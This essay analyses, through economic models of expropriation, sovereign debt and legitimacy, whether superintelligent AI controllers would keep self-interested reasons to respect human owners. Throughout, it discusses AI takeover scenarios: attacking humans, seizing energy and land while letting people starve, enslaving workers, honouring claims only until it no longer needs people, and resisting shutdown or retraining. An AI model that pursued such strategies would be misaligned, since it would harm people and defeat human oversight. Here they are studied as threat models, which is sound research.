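# Whether superintelligent AI controllers would keep reasons to respect human owners

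## Why controllers hold back today, and what changes when human capital is not needed

People own many things they do not manage, such as company shares, government bonds and land that someone else farms. If superintelligent AI systems, meaning systems far more capable than any human, came to manage most of the economy, people could still hold such claims but have no say over the assets behind them. Whether the AI systems would honour those claims is an open question. Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem for decades, because shareholders who run a company can often take from those who don't.

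The *controller* is the party that decides how to use an asset. *Human owners* are people who hold legal claims on assets they do not run. *Expropriation* means taking the value of an owner's claim without agreed payment, either openly or by less obvious means such as dilution (issuing new shares cheaply to oneself), levies or rule changes.

A founding family might hold 60 percent of a cement company's shares and pick its managers, which makes the family the controller, while several thousand savers hold the other 40 percent. If the family also owns all of a building firm, and the cement company sells to that firm at half the market price, profit that belonged partly to the savers moves to a business in which they own nothing. *Investor protection and corporate governance* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2000) lists this practice alongside plain theft of profits, selling assets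 or new shares cheaply to a firm the insiders own, inflated executive pay and jobs for unqualified relatives. Much of this is legal, but it leaves the savers about as badly off as theft would.

Suppose the savers' stake is worth 110 million to whoever holds it, and moving it out of the company costs the family 10 million in lawyers, shell companies and wasteful deals. The *gain from taking*, G, is then 100 million. Why would the family leave that money in the company?

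### The reputation model

One answer is that the family will want outside money again. It may plan a new kiln next year and another plant after that, and savers who have watched it strip the company will not buy the next issue of shares. Let V be the value to the controller, per period, of continued access to outside capital. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the weight between 0 and 1 that the controller gives to a payoff one period later. A controller that takes today loses V next period, which is worth δV now, then V again the period after, worth δ²V, and so on without end. The sum of that series is δV/(1−δ), so the controller refrains when

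G ≤ δV/(1−δ).

With G = 100, V = 10 and δ = 0.95, future access is worth 9.5/0.05 = 190, which is more than G, so the family leaves the savers alone. If the cement market weakens and new plants look less attractive, so that access is worth only 4 a period, the right-hand side drops to 76 and the family takes from the savers. The family's character and the law are the same in both cases. The break-even value of V is about 5.3.

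The formula favors restraint by assuming that investors never come back. If they come back after fourteen periods, the loss is worth only about 97, and the controller takes even at V = 10.

The case that matters for AI is one where the controller may permanently stop needing human capital. Suppose the chance of this is 10 percent each period. A payoff one period ahead now counts only if the controller still needs human capital then, so the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Access is then worth 8.55/0.145, or about 59. This is well below 100, so restraint fails even while human money is still worth a full 10 a period to the controller. It would fail at any chance above roughly 4.3 percent a period.

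In this example, greater patience can't make up the difference. Even an AI controller that cared about the distant future as much as the present (δ = 1) would value access at only 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 90.

A known end date does more damage, through what game theorists call unravelling. Suppose everyone knows that the controller will need outside money through year 30 and never again. In year 16, the remaining fourteen years of access are worth about 97, which is too little to deter the controller, so it takes then. Investors can work this out too, so they will put in nothing from year 16 on, and access will end after year 15. That leaves only fourteen years of access after year 1, so the controller takes in year 1, even though it needs outside capital for thirty years.

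The unravelling argument is fragile because it requires everyone to know the date when human capital stops mattering, and to know that the controller is purely self-interested. If investors think the controller might honour claims for their own sake, even a selfish one has some reason to keep honouring them until near the end. Nobody is likely to know the year in advance, so the 10 percent version probably fits the AI case better. Even in that version, owners who count on the controller's need for money should expect trouble once the controller begins to foresee the end of that need, possibly long before it happens.

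### A debtor with somewhere else to save

All of this treats V as given. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, gave a reason to think that V is often close to zero. They studied loans to the governments of small, poor countries. Foreign banks can seize very little when such a government defaults. The standard explanation at the time for why it would still repay was the one above, that a government that defaults loses access to future loans. Bulow and Rogoff argued that this explanation fails under fairly general conditions.

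For example, a country owes 100, the most its lenders will ever allow, and pays 5 a year in interest. One year it defaults and deposits that year's 5 in a foreign bank at the same 5 percent. The next year it has no interest to pay and earns 0.25 on the deposit. It is better off in every year from then on, and it has started an emergency reserve with money it would otherwise have sent to its creditors.

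The objection is that countries borrow mainly to smooth out good and bad years, which a small deposit won't do. The formal proof, already set out in a working paper by Bulow and Rogoff (1988), addresses this. After defaulting, the country can still buy what they call cash-in-advance contracts. It pays now and later receives a payout that varies with how its economy does and never falls below zero. Its bad reputation doesn't prevent this, because it pays first.

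Let W be the market value of the country's entire future output, let D be the value of its debt, and let k be the smallest fraction such that D never exceeds kW. Bulow and Rogoff consider a moment when the country's debt is close to that ceiling. The country can then stop paying its lenders and buy a chain of cash-in-advance contracts instead. In the first period, these cost no more than the repayment it skipped. In every later period, its net payment is the old repayment minus k times that period's output. So if k is above zero, default leaves the country with more to spend while its lenders get nothing. Lenders who understand this won't lend, so k must be zero and the country can't borrow on its reputation alone.

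They then consider what happens when creditors can penalize a defaulter by blocking its trade or seizing its assets abroad. Lending becomes possible, but the debt can never exceed the expected present value of those penalties, and a good repayment record does not raise this limit. They cite historical work by Eichengreen and by Lindert and Morton, in which a country's access to credit seemed to depend on its trade and national income and hardly at all on whether it had repaid in the past.

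The theorem applies to a small borrower that faces many competing lenders and has somewhere safe to save. In the paper, the borrower saves at a foreign bank, which honours deposits because the courts in its own country make it do so. Bulow and Rogoff also allow the country to stockpile gold and foreign currency. An AI system that ran mines, power stations and chip factories would have better options, because it could save by building more of them, without having to trust a bank. On this point, the AI case looks worse for the owners than the sovereign one. In the inequality, V has to be the advantage of outside capital over what the controller could do with its own savings. Expropriation adds to those savings, so the 190 in the worked example is probably an upper limit.

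### The Asian crisis

Companies do raise money from strangers, though, and mostly they pay dividends. If reputation is so weak, something else must explain this, and the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 can help identify it. When investors pulled out of emerging markets, the prospects of whole economies worsened at once, which in the model is a sudden fall in V.

Johnson, Boone and colleagues (2000) reasoned in *Corporate governance in the Asian financial crisis* that insiders in countries with weak investor protection may treat outsiders well while prospects are good and they want more external finance. When prospects worsen, the insiders expropriate more, and the outsiders can do little about it. Share prices and currencies should then fall furthest where the law is weakest. According to La Porta and colleagues, the paper compared currency depreciation and stock market declines across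 25 countries with indices of investor protection and the quality of law enforcement. These governance measures strongly predicted the size of the falls, and did so better than the macroeconomic variables that had dominated the policy debate.

This fits the model, but the study has no direct observations of controlling shareholders taking anything. In the earlier working paper, Johnson, Boone and colleagues (1999) offer expropriation as "a possible explanation". Countries with poor courts tend to have other weaknesses that could make a currency fall. Prices could also have dropped because investors feared theft that mostly never happened. A sample of 25 countries limits how well anyone can separate these explanations.

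Data on individual firms help somewhat, because national courts and currencies are a less convincing explanation for a gap between firms. Lemmon and Lins's *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* uses data on more than 800 firms in eight East Asian countries and treats the crisis as a shock to investment opportunities that raised the incentive to expropriate. Many of the region's families held companies through pyramids, in which a family-controlled holding company in turn controls a subsidiary. The family can then direct the subsidiary while owning only a small part of its profits, so it bears little of the loss when it strips the subsidiary. Tobin's Q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, fell 12 percent more in the firms whose minority shareholders ran the greatest risk of expropriation. This is still evidence about market values,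 from which the expropriation is inferred.

There are also contrary anecdotes from the crisis, in which some controlling owners quietly put private money into their companies to keep them alive. This fits the model, since an owner who expects good years after the bad ones still has a large V to protect. But it suggests that a temporary fall in V is a mild test, because if human capital became permanently useless, there would be no recovery to wait for.

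La Porta and colleagues argue that law was the main thing holding insiders back in the better-protected countries. They say good law makes the technology of expropriation less efficient. Insiders who could once pocket the profits directly must set up intermediaries and disguise transfers, until at some point it is cheaper to pay the dividend. In the cement example, the cost of moving the stake rises from 10 towards 110 and G shrinks towards zero. They add that outside investors depend on the law more than employees or suppliers do, because employees and suppliers remain "continually useful" to the firm, while the firm can manage without an investor once it has the money.

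Humans who lived entirely off their property in an AI-run economy would all be in the investor's position. Unlike the cement company's savers, they would also face the risk that the controllers, or systems like them, would do much of the work of the courts, regulators and police that impose penalties today. If so, the law would no longer restrain the controllers from outside, and somebody would need a reason to keep enforcing it.

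### Which reputation disappears

The inequality can mislead here because "reputation" covers two things. The cement family has a reputation with the savers, who decide whether to give it money again. It also has a reputation for how it treated the savers among other people it deals with, such as the bank that lends it working capital, the quarry that supplies it on credit, and the neighbour with whom it might share a rail line. When the family stops needing the savers' money, only the savers' opinion stops mattering, and the bank and the quarry may still judge the family by how it treated them.

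Once an AI controller no longer needs human capital, the human owners themselves contribute nothing to V. Other AI systems that trade with the controller might still contribute something, but with G = 100 and δ = 0.95 they would have to contribute at least 5.3 a period for restraint to hold. Bulow and Rogoff allow for this kind of spillover, as when a country's default on its debts sets off a trade war. They say the threat of a trade war can support some lending, but only up to what the war would cost the defaulter. This arithmetic does not show whether AI systems would think worse of a partner for cheating humans or would regard the cheating as a matter between that partner and the humans.

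So controllers that lose the capital motive would not necessarily take everything, but any self-interested restraint would need another source. A *residual motive* is a self-interested reason for restraint that remains once the controller no longer needs human capital. An AI system that valued keeping its promises or cared about people might show restraint without one, but residual motives matter in case it has no such values. There are several candidates, and four questions help to sort them.

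1. Who imposes the cost? In the capital case the investors do it themselves, by keeping their money. A cost that depends on someone else's action is only as reliable as that party's own reasons for acting.

2. Does the motive survive human uselessness? A motive is *durable* if it still works after humans have lost both their economic usefulness and the power to retaliate unaided. The need for human capital fails this by definition, and the 10 percent example suggests that it fails early.

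3. Which kinds of taking does it cover? Savers punish what they notice and recognise as betrayal. Seizing their shares would qualify. A slightly low price on cement, year after year, might not.

4. Does it need more than one powerful AI? A *singleton* is a single agent, or a perfectly united group, with no rival able to resist it. The need for capital would restrain even a singleton for as long as it wanted human money, but a motive that works through the reactions of other AI systems has nothing to work through if there are no others. Guive Assadi, who argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would usually have good reason to leave human property alone, accepts this limit. If only one agent matters, he writes, it has no instrumental reason to hold back from taking everything. He thinks the sudden leap in capability that could produce such an agent is unlikely, and he puts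 a runaway feedback loop in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. That is a personal estimate, and he calls the data behind it extremely noisy.

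## Dependence on human labour and infrastructure

A controller that no longer needs people's savings might still need their work. If AI systems can't run mines, mend power lines and staff chip factories by themselves, a controller that starved or killed the people who do these jobs would lose what they produce. It would lose this output whether or not it had rivals, so this motive would restrain even a singleton.

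The people who do the work are often not the people who own things, though. A power engineer may own very little, while a retired teacher may live entirely off a pension fund. Most arguments from dependence are about people like the engineer, whose labour AI controllers would need.

### Trade as a way out of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, start from the present legal position, in which an AI system is the property of the company that built it. If the system pursues goals that the company doesn't share, the company will want to shut it down or retrain it. A system that can plan ahead will want to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI systems as two players with two options each. A player can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other and get on with its own business. The AI's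 payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So it attacks either way, and humans reason the same way about the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with 1,000 when peace would have given each 3,000.

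A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would remain to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a bare right not to be switched off would do much. It would benefit AI systems only at human expense, so AI systems would expect humans to withdraw it sooner or later. Their proposal is to give AI systems ordinary rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. (Whether lawmakers should do this is a separate matter.)

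A single sale of goods is a small prisoner's dilemma when nobody enforces it. The buyer and seller would each rather keep both the money and the goods, so no sale takes place and each gets 1 instead of the 3 that an honest sale would have given them. A court that awards damages cuts the reward for cheating from 5 to 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word. A successful surprise attack yields 5,000 but ends the game, whereas two parties who keep trading at 3 per sale will each have earned 5,001 after 1,667 sales.

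That count ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that more sales were necessary. But with a discount factor of 0.95 per sale, even an endless series of sales is worth only 60, so no number of sales would be enough. The argument works if sales are frequent. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, 84 sales a year would be enough, or 242 if humans also had a 10 percent chance each year of running out of things to sell. A real economy would have far more sales than that, although the payoffs are only illustrative. Trade makes peace the better outcome for both sides if each can trust the other to choose it, but some danger remains because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking.

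Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans have nothing to offer, contract rights will produce no safety, and AI systems will again do best by seizing human resources immediately. People could sell land or computers until the AI systems had bought what they wanted, but after that, safety would depend on human labour being worth something. Their argument is mainly about AI systems of moderate power, which could hurt humanity badly but would run real risks in a war. If an AI could win easily and had no use for human work, they don't think the choice of legal rights would matter, since humans would be "dead either way".

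Their game also treats the 5,000 prize for attacking as fixed, while the gains from trade keep growing. But a captured farm or factory goes on producing after the attack. Whether seizing it is more profitable than trading depends on how much it produces without its former owners.

### Thompson's model

Thompson (2025) includes this quantity in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He imagines a superintelligent AI that maximizes paperclip production and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans produce and own. Thompson then makes the humans' position worse in stages.

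At the start, human governments can still punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. The AI would rather steal zinc than pay for it if it could avoid punishment, but it would rather pay than be punished. Humans will carry out the punishment only if doing so harms them less than tolerating the theft. If so, the AI expects the punishment and buys the zinc.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that it has equally strong rivals, each dominant in its own area. People can move some of their zinc production to an area where the local AI takes less. This gives each AI a reason to take only part of the output, leaving enough to discourage people from moving. The option to move protects people who can take their productive capacity with them, but not the owner of a field, who would have to leave it behind.

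Thompson then considers a case in which people cannot leave for a rival AI, because one AI dominates everywhere or the rivals collude. He argues that even then, the AI has a reason to limit what it takes, because it has a stake in everything people will produce later. If it seizes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce much next year. The idea comes from Mancur Olson's work on autocrats.

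Let S be what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets each year after that, and T what it gets each year if it only taxes. Taxing forever is worth T/(1−δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1−δ). So taxing is at least as good when

T/(1−δ) ≥ S + δs/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives T ≥ (1−δ)S + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is the discounted drop in income that would follow a theft, and the right-hand side is what the AI gives up this year by not stealing. The same condition applies to the AI with rivals, where T is the amount it skims and s is what remains after people have left.

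Thompson gives no figures, but if S = 100, T = 40 and s = 5, then δ has to be at least 60/95, or about 0.63. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 values taxing at 800 and stealing at 195, so it taxes. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be very patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

With these numbers, the AI would also have reason for restraint even if human work might become useless again. A 10 percent chance of this each year lowers the effective discount factor to 0.855, assuming the AI's earlier conduct would not affect how it treated people afterwards. This is still well above 0.63, whereas the need for human capital failed the same test.

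But the result requires s to be small, meaning that people produce much less after someone has robbed them. That assumption is reasonable for zinc miners but not for a field that robots farm or a share in a factory with no human staff, since the yield there doesn't depend on whether the owner feels secure.

If s = 40, the threshold becomes 60/60 = 1, and no discount factor below 1 reaches it. From the second year on, the AI gets 40 a year whether it stole or taxed, and if it stole, it also has the extra 60 from the first year. A more patient AI gives more weight to later losses, but here stealing causes none. Thompson rules this case out by assuming throughout that T is larger than s.

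Even s = 40 is probably generous to the owners. Suppose a field yields 100 a year and the AI takes 40 in tax. If the AI seizes the field, it gets all 100 every year, so it gains more by seizing the field even if it cares about the distant future as much as the present.

So under Thompson's model, people who produce things have some protection, but people who only own productive assets have none. Even a small contribution can be enough. With δ at 0.95, T at 40 and S at 100, taxing yields more than seizing until s reaches about 37, so an owner whose cooperation was worth just over 3 a year would be safe from total seizure. But the AI must actually lose that 3 when it takes the property. That might be true for a farmer who alone knew how the field drained, but it would not be true for a bondholder.

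The producers don't get secure property either. Thompson describes the tax as a kind of theft because people receive nothing in return. He also says enslavement fits his model. A patient AI that owned people would have reason to give them food, healthcare and education if that raised their output over time, but no reason to let them keep their shares.

In the last and bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in later output. People can still protect themselves by producing only enough zinc to live on, so an AI that wants more has to pay before they make it. If trading is worth E to the AI and leaving people alone is worth I, it will pay in advance when its discount factor is at least I/E, which is 0.75 if E = 60 and I = 45. Thompson adapts the idea from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

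The strategy works because nobody can steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. But land, houses and shares in a pension fund already exist, so a pensioner has nothing to withhold. The strategy also assumes that the AI can't force people to work, which is hard to reconcile with what Thompson says about enslavement.

Human governments are a rough comparison. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep governments accountable. He says rulers with oil wells can ignore their people, and often do. An oil well is close to the case where s equals T, because it brings in nearly the same revenue however the ruler treats the public. Binder thinks full automation could put every state in the same position as these rulers.

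### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein think human work might stay useful for a very long time, even if AI systems became better than people at every task. Their example is a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost billing, so she hires Betty. Economists say that Betty has a *comparative advantage* in tax returns, because she gives up less to do them.

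Salib and Goldstein consider an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than any person could, but steering repair robots would use computing power that it could otherwise spend finding primes. It might prefer to give people something it could easily produce, such as the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for the repairs. It would gain more from handing over other work as it became better at finding primes.

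Salib and Goldstein add an important condition: the resource the AI is short of must not be one that people also use up. If the AI is short of chips, it can hire people, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But if it is short of energy, everyone it employs consumes energy it wants for itself. In that case, they say, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and let people starve.

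They add that a more powerful AI might solve the energy shortage itself, perhaps by building fusion reactors. But Binder's estimates suggest that a fully automated economy would be short of energy, among other inputs, at least for a while. He used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to work out how fast such an economy could grow. He found that its physical output could double roughly every year, or closer to every two years if it gave up fossil fuels for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's production costs. In his simulation of the early build-out, electricity generation also grows relatively slowly.

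A second problem is that wages could fall too low to live on. Comparative advantage means only that there is some price at which both sides gain from a trade. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Even if the robot lasted only a year, it would cost about $3.40 per hour of work to buy. Power, repairs and computing would add to that, but no employer would pay a person much more than the total for the same job. As robots became cheaper, the most a person could earn would also fall, and comparative advantage would not keep it above the cost of food.

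The land problem seems more serious for owners. In the standard argument, the choice is between trading and not trading, and each side keeps what it has either way. But a controller that can take the other side's property has a third option. Suppose the people of a district do repair work that is worth 10 a year to the AI systems after wages, and the land they live on would yield 50 a year under solar panels. Trading with these people would leave the AI systems 10 a year better off than ignoring them, but clearing the district would leave the systems 40 a year better off than trading.

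Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that an industry reaches "supremacy" when removing all the humans would raise its productivity. Chess has already reached this stage, since a person who teams up with a chess program can only slow it down. At that stage, Cotra writes, people are no longer worth the trouble of dealing with them or the food that keeps them alive. This is compatible with comparative advantage. An AI could still, in principle, find some task worth giving to a person who needed no food, housing or supervision, but real people need all three.

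Human work could well become more valuable before it becomes less valuable. Binder expects that investors would rush to build robots and automated factories once AI could do people's cognitive work, and that more people might work in factories during the boom. He also notes that if machines could do all but one task in twenty, everyone could move to the remaining tasks, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. People would have considerable bargaining power during that time, but Binder thinks the last tasks would probably be automated by the end of it.

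### Chips, power and repair

An AI system needs electricity and working chips even if it doesn't want to hire anyone. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a test for when AI systems no longer depend on humans. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Current systems are nowhere near self-sufficient.

Her essay, which first appeared in Planned Obsolescence, lists what the AI systems would have to do. They would have to keep power plants and data centres running, and repair and eventually replace whatever broke. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and new power sources for the chips. Robots would have to do all the physical work, including building more robots. Over longer periods, the AI systems would also have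 to cope with shortages, their own pollution and rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people are needed to sustain the current AI population. In a conversation with Timothy B. Lee published as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions, and says she would like someone to map the whole system properly. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, stresses how scattered the work is. If a machine can do 99 percent of the job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1 percent. People also have to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them.

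Chip factories are probably the hardest part to replace. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. According to *The Silicon Leash*, an essay on a personal blog, only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. Lee adds that much of what chip workers know isn't written down. He thinks that if these workers all disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI companies could make money by training systems on this kind of knowledge, and that a capable enough system could relearn the rest by trial and error.

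They also disagree about robots. Cotra says manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that the robots aren't very useful yet. She thinks the main reason is poor control software, which better AI would fix. Binder agrees, and notes that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Lee is more worried about the hardware. He says robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, and a robot that breaks down every week won't replace a human body that can work for decades. He mentions a company whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well six years before the conversation. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

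Their forecasts differ accordingly. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Lee's examples of slow progress come from commercial products that people developed, financed and repaired, so they may be a poor guide to a world with billions of capable AI workers. Binder assumes such a world but still expects total economic output to take several years to double at first, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. *The industrial explosion* reports that the number of robots in the world last took six years to double, and tentatively estimates that the doubling time could fall to about a year with abundant AI labour and current physical technology.

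Physical dependence therefore looks real and likely to last at least some years after AI systems can do most cognitive work, but it gives owners only weak protection. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society by giving orders through earpieces to workers who wear cameras. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this, and he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, but those workers wouldn't have to own anything.

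The protection humans get from being needed also depends on how many of them AI systems need. Cotra points out that once the systems need only a few thousand people, they could rely on a small group of volunteers or coerced workers. The other eight billion people would then have no leverage over them, even though the systems would still depend on some humans. Most owners would therefore lose this protection well before AI systems became self-sufficient, unless people deliberately build in dependence.

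A controller could also foresee the end of its dependence on humans and prepare for it. It might honour every share and bond while it built robots, then stop honouring them once it had enough robots. Until then, owners would see the same behaviour from this controller as from one that meant to honour their claims permanently.

### The threat of damage

People who are useless to a controller might still be able to hurt it. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than that.

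The argument does not depend on even odds. Suppose the AI is certain to win, but the war would still destroy 20 percent of everything. The AI would end up with 80 percent, so it has no reason to start a war against people who own less than 20 percent. In this simple version, people can protect only as large a share as they can destroy, so if they could destroy only 1 percent, they could protect only 1 percent. The damage can include their own property, as when retreating armies have burned their own crops.

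Guive Assadi's case for AI property rights doesn't assume that AI systems will want to hire anyone. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, he said that weak groups often seriously harm much stronger ones, as in every insurgency. The host, Daniel Filan, noted that the more valuable the AI systems' possessions became, the more people could destroy, unless the AI systems also became much better at protecting them. Assadi didn't claim to have a strong view on this and didn't rest his case on it.

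The threat of human sabotage probably wouldn't give an AI controller a reliable reason to respect human owners. Human insurgents have usually fought opponents who relied on roads, soldiers and local cooperation, and who cared about their own casualties. An AI controller, by contrast, could spread copies of itself widely and watch for sabotage everywhere at once. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI with sufficiently fast and precise weapons would leave people no time to destroy anything. The threat also depends on humans being able to retaliate without AI help, so it isn't durable.

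The threat also deters only some kinds of taking. Suppose people own 15 percent of the world's resources and could destroy 20 percent. An AI that openly seized all their property would lose more than it gained if they fought back. But a levy of 1 percent a year on their property would take only 0.15 percent of the world's resources in the first year. Anyone who attacked a power station in response would be risking their life, and everything people still owned, over that amount. The same would be true each year, and after about 69 years half of their property would be gone.

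## The need to be accepted as a rightful controller

Sabotage is an extreme form of noncooperation, and every government faces milder forms. People hide income from the tax office, ignore court orders and don't report crimes. Governing is much easier when most people obey because they believe the government has a right to give orders. An AI controller that needed this kind of obedience from humans would have a reason not to rob them.

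*Legitimacy* is the belief among the governed that a controller has the right to control them. It leads them to comply without payment or force. Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, describes people who follow decisions voluntarily because they feel they ought to.

Legitimacy differs from popularity. A driver can despise the mayor and still pay a parking fine because she thinks the city is entitled to collect it. Legitimacy also differs from legality, since a law can be valid even if hardly anyone accepts it. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) mentions a development levy in Tanzania and a graduated tax in Uganda that people widely evaded because they thought the taxes were grossly unjust.

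A reputation for keeping promises is different from legitimacy. Levi and colleagues treat it as one cause of legitimacy, because people who trust officials to deliver what they promised, and who think the procedures are fair, are more likely to feel obliged to obey. But an occupying army could keep every promise and still seem to have no right to be there.

The need for legitimacy might lead an AI controller to respect the property of shareholders and landowners. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept authority: legality, long tradition and a leader's exceptional personal qualities. A new AI controller would have no tradition behind it, but it could claim legality if company boards and parliaments had appointed it under existing rules. According to Weber, people who accept legal authority feel they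 owe obedience to the rules, and to an official only within the limits of the office. The same body of law determines who owns land and shares, so a controller that disregarded their ownership would be undermining the rules that gave it a right to govern.

This protection is weaker for the very rich, because most people own little. A controller that confiscated the thousand largest fortunes and shared them out might well seem more legitimate to everyone else.

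### What legitimacy saves a ruler

Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, explains why controlling people by force takes a lot of resources. The chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does, so the authorities have to watch people who are trying to hide. They also have to keep watching, because many people go back to what they were doing once the police leave. Tyler cites an observational study that found a disobedience rate of around 22 percent in encounters with the police. He also reports that belief in legitimacy predicted compliance better than people's estimates of the risk of punishment. The police also need kinds of help that they can't get through threats, such as residents volunteering what they know about a crime.

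Levi and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. They found that people who thought their government was trustworthy and its procedures were fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. The survey recorded attitudes, so it is weaker evidence about what people did. People who already accepted a government may also have judged its conduct more favorably.

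A ruler also needs supporters who will act together. Weber observed that ruling many people normally takes a staff, and that a staff loyal only for material reasons is relatively unstable. If officials believe their chief is entitled to command, each can expect the others to carry out orders even when the pay is late.

Let C be the extra yearly cost of governing people who think the controller has no right to rule. If taking human property would permanently end the controller's legitimacy, C can replace the value of outside capital in the inequality for the cement company. With the same G and δ as before, C has to be at least about 5.3 to prevent the taking. If there is also a 10 percent chance each year that human disobedience will permanently stop mattering, C has to be at least about 17.

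### When human disobedience costs little

The size of C depends on what people can refuse to do. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to fire and taxpayers can hide money. People who don't work or fight, and whose savings are in accounts that AI systems run, can refuse very little.

How much the controller needs acceptance also depends on what it wants to take. Clearing a family off a farm requires somebody to go there and move them, and they may resist, whereas the controller can cancel a bond by changing a database, without the bondholder's cooperation. So the need for acceptance would probably protect homes better than it would protect the financial claims that most owners would live on.

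AI would make surveillance cheaper as well, which weakens Tyler's argument about the cost of force. Cheaper surveillance could lead to a situation Weber described, in which a ruler who shares interests with his staff and has helpless subjects can "drop even the pretence of a claim to legitimacy". Weber thought the staff's acceptance of the ruler would still matter. But if the staff were AI systems, human opinion would matter only if those systems cared about it.

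Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states could drift towards this position without any AI system seizing power. Like Binder, they start from the state's need for taxpayers and soldiers, which they think may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. They attribute public education and wider political rights partly to the state's need for educated workers and motivated soldiers. A government also can't go too far in antagonizing its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, because the soldiers and police could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Each step in replacing workers, officials and troops with AI systems might make the state more efficient. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state did.

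Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution could make this worse. A state depends on its citizens when their taxes fund it, but this dependence reverses when they live on state payments. Shareholders would still need the state to enforce their claims on companies, even though their dividends come from those companies. The state would need shareholders no more than it needed anyone else.

Binder's point that rulers with oil wells often ignore their people fits some oil states much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each took in a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat throughout. Yet between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers of oil states spend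 on the public when they see a threat to their own survival. If so, Oman's example should not reassure human owners much, because their power to threaten a revolt would not last.

Norway is more encouraging. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades when it found oil, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the needs that helped produce them, which is probably the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues. But although oil made Norwegians' taxes less necessary, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and army.

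Another reply is that the drift might never finish. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. In the early years, people would still have votes and many of the important jobs, which they could use to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would succeed, because companies that profited from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion.

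### The comparison with pensioners

Rich countries already transfer large sums to people who don't work. A software engineer in her thirties gives up a noticeable part of her salary to support retired people she has never met, some of whom are richer than she is. She probably wouldn't do this voluntarily, but she pays because hiding from the tax office or emigrating would leave her worse off.

An optimist can imagine AI systems treating humans in the same way. If the AIs' businesses relied on the contracts, courts and banks that also protected human property, paying taxes and dividends might be cheaper for them than leaving the system, even if they didn't care about humans. These payments would have to stay moderate, though, since a tax of 99 percent would drive the engineer away too.

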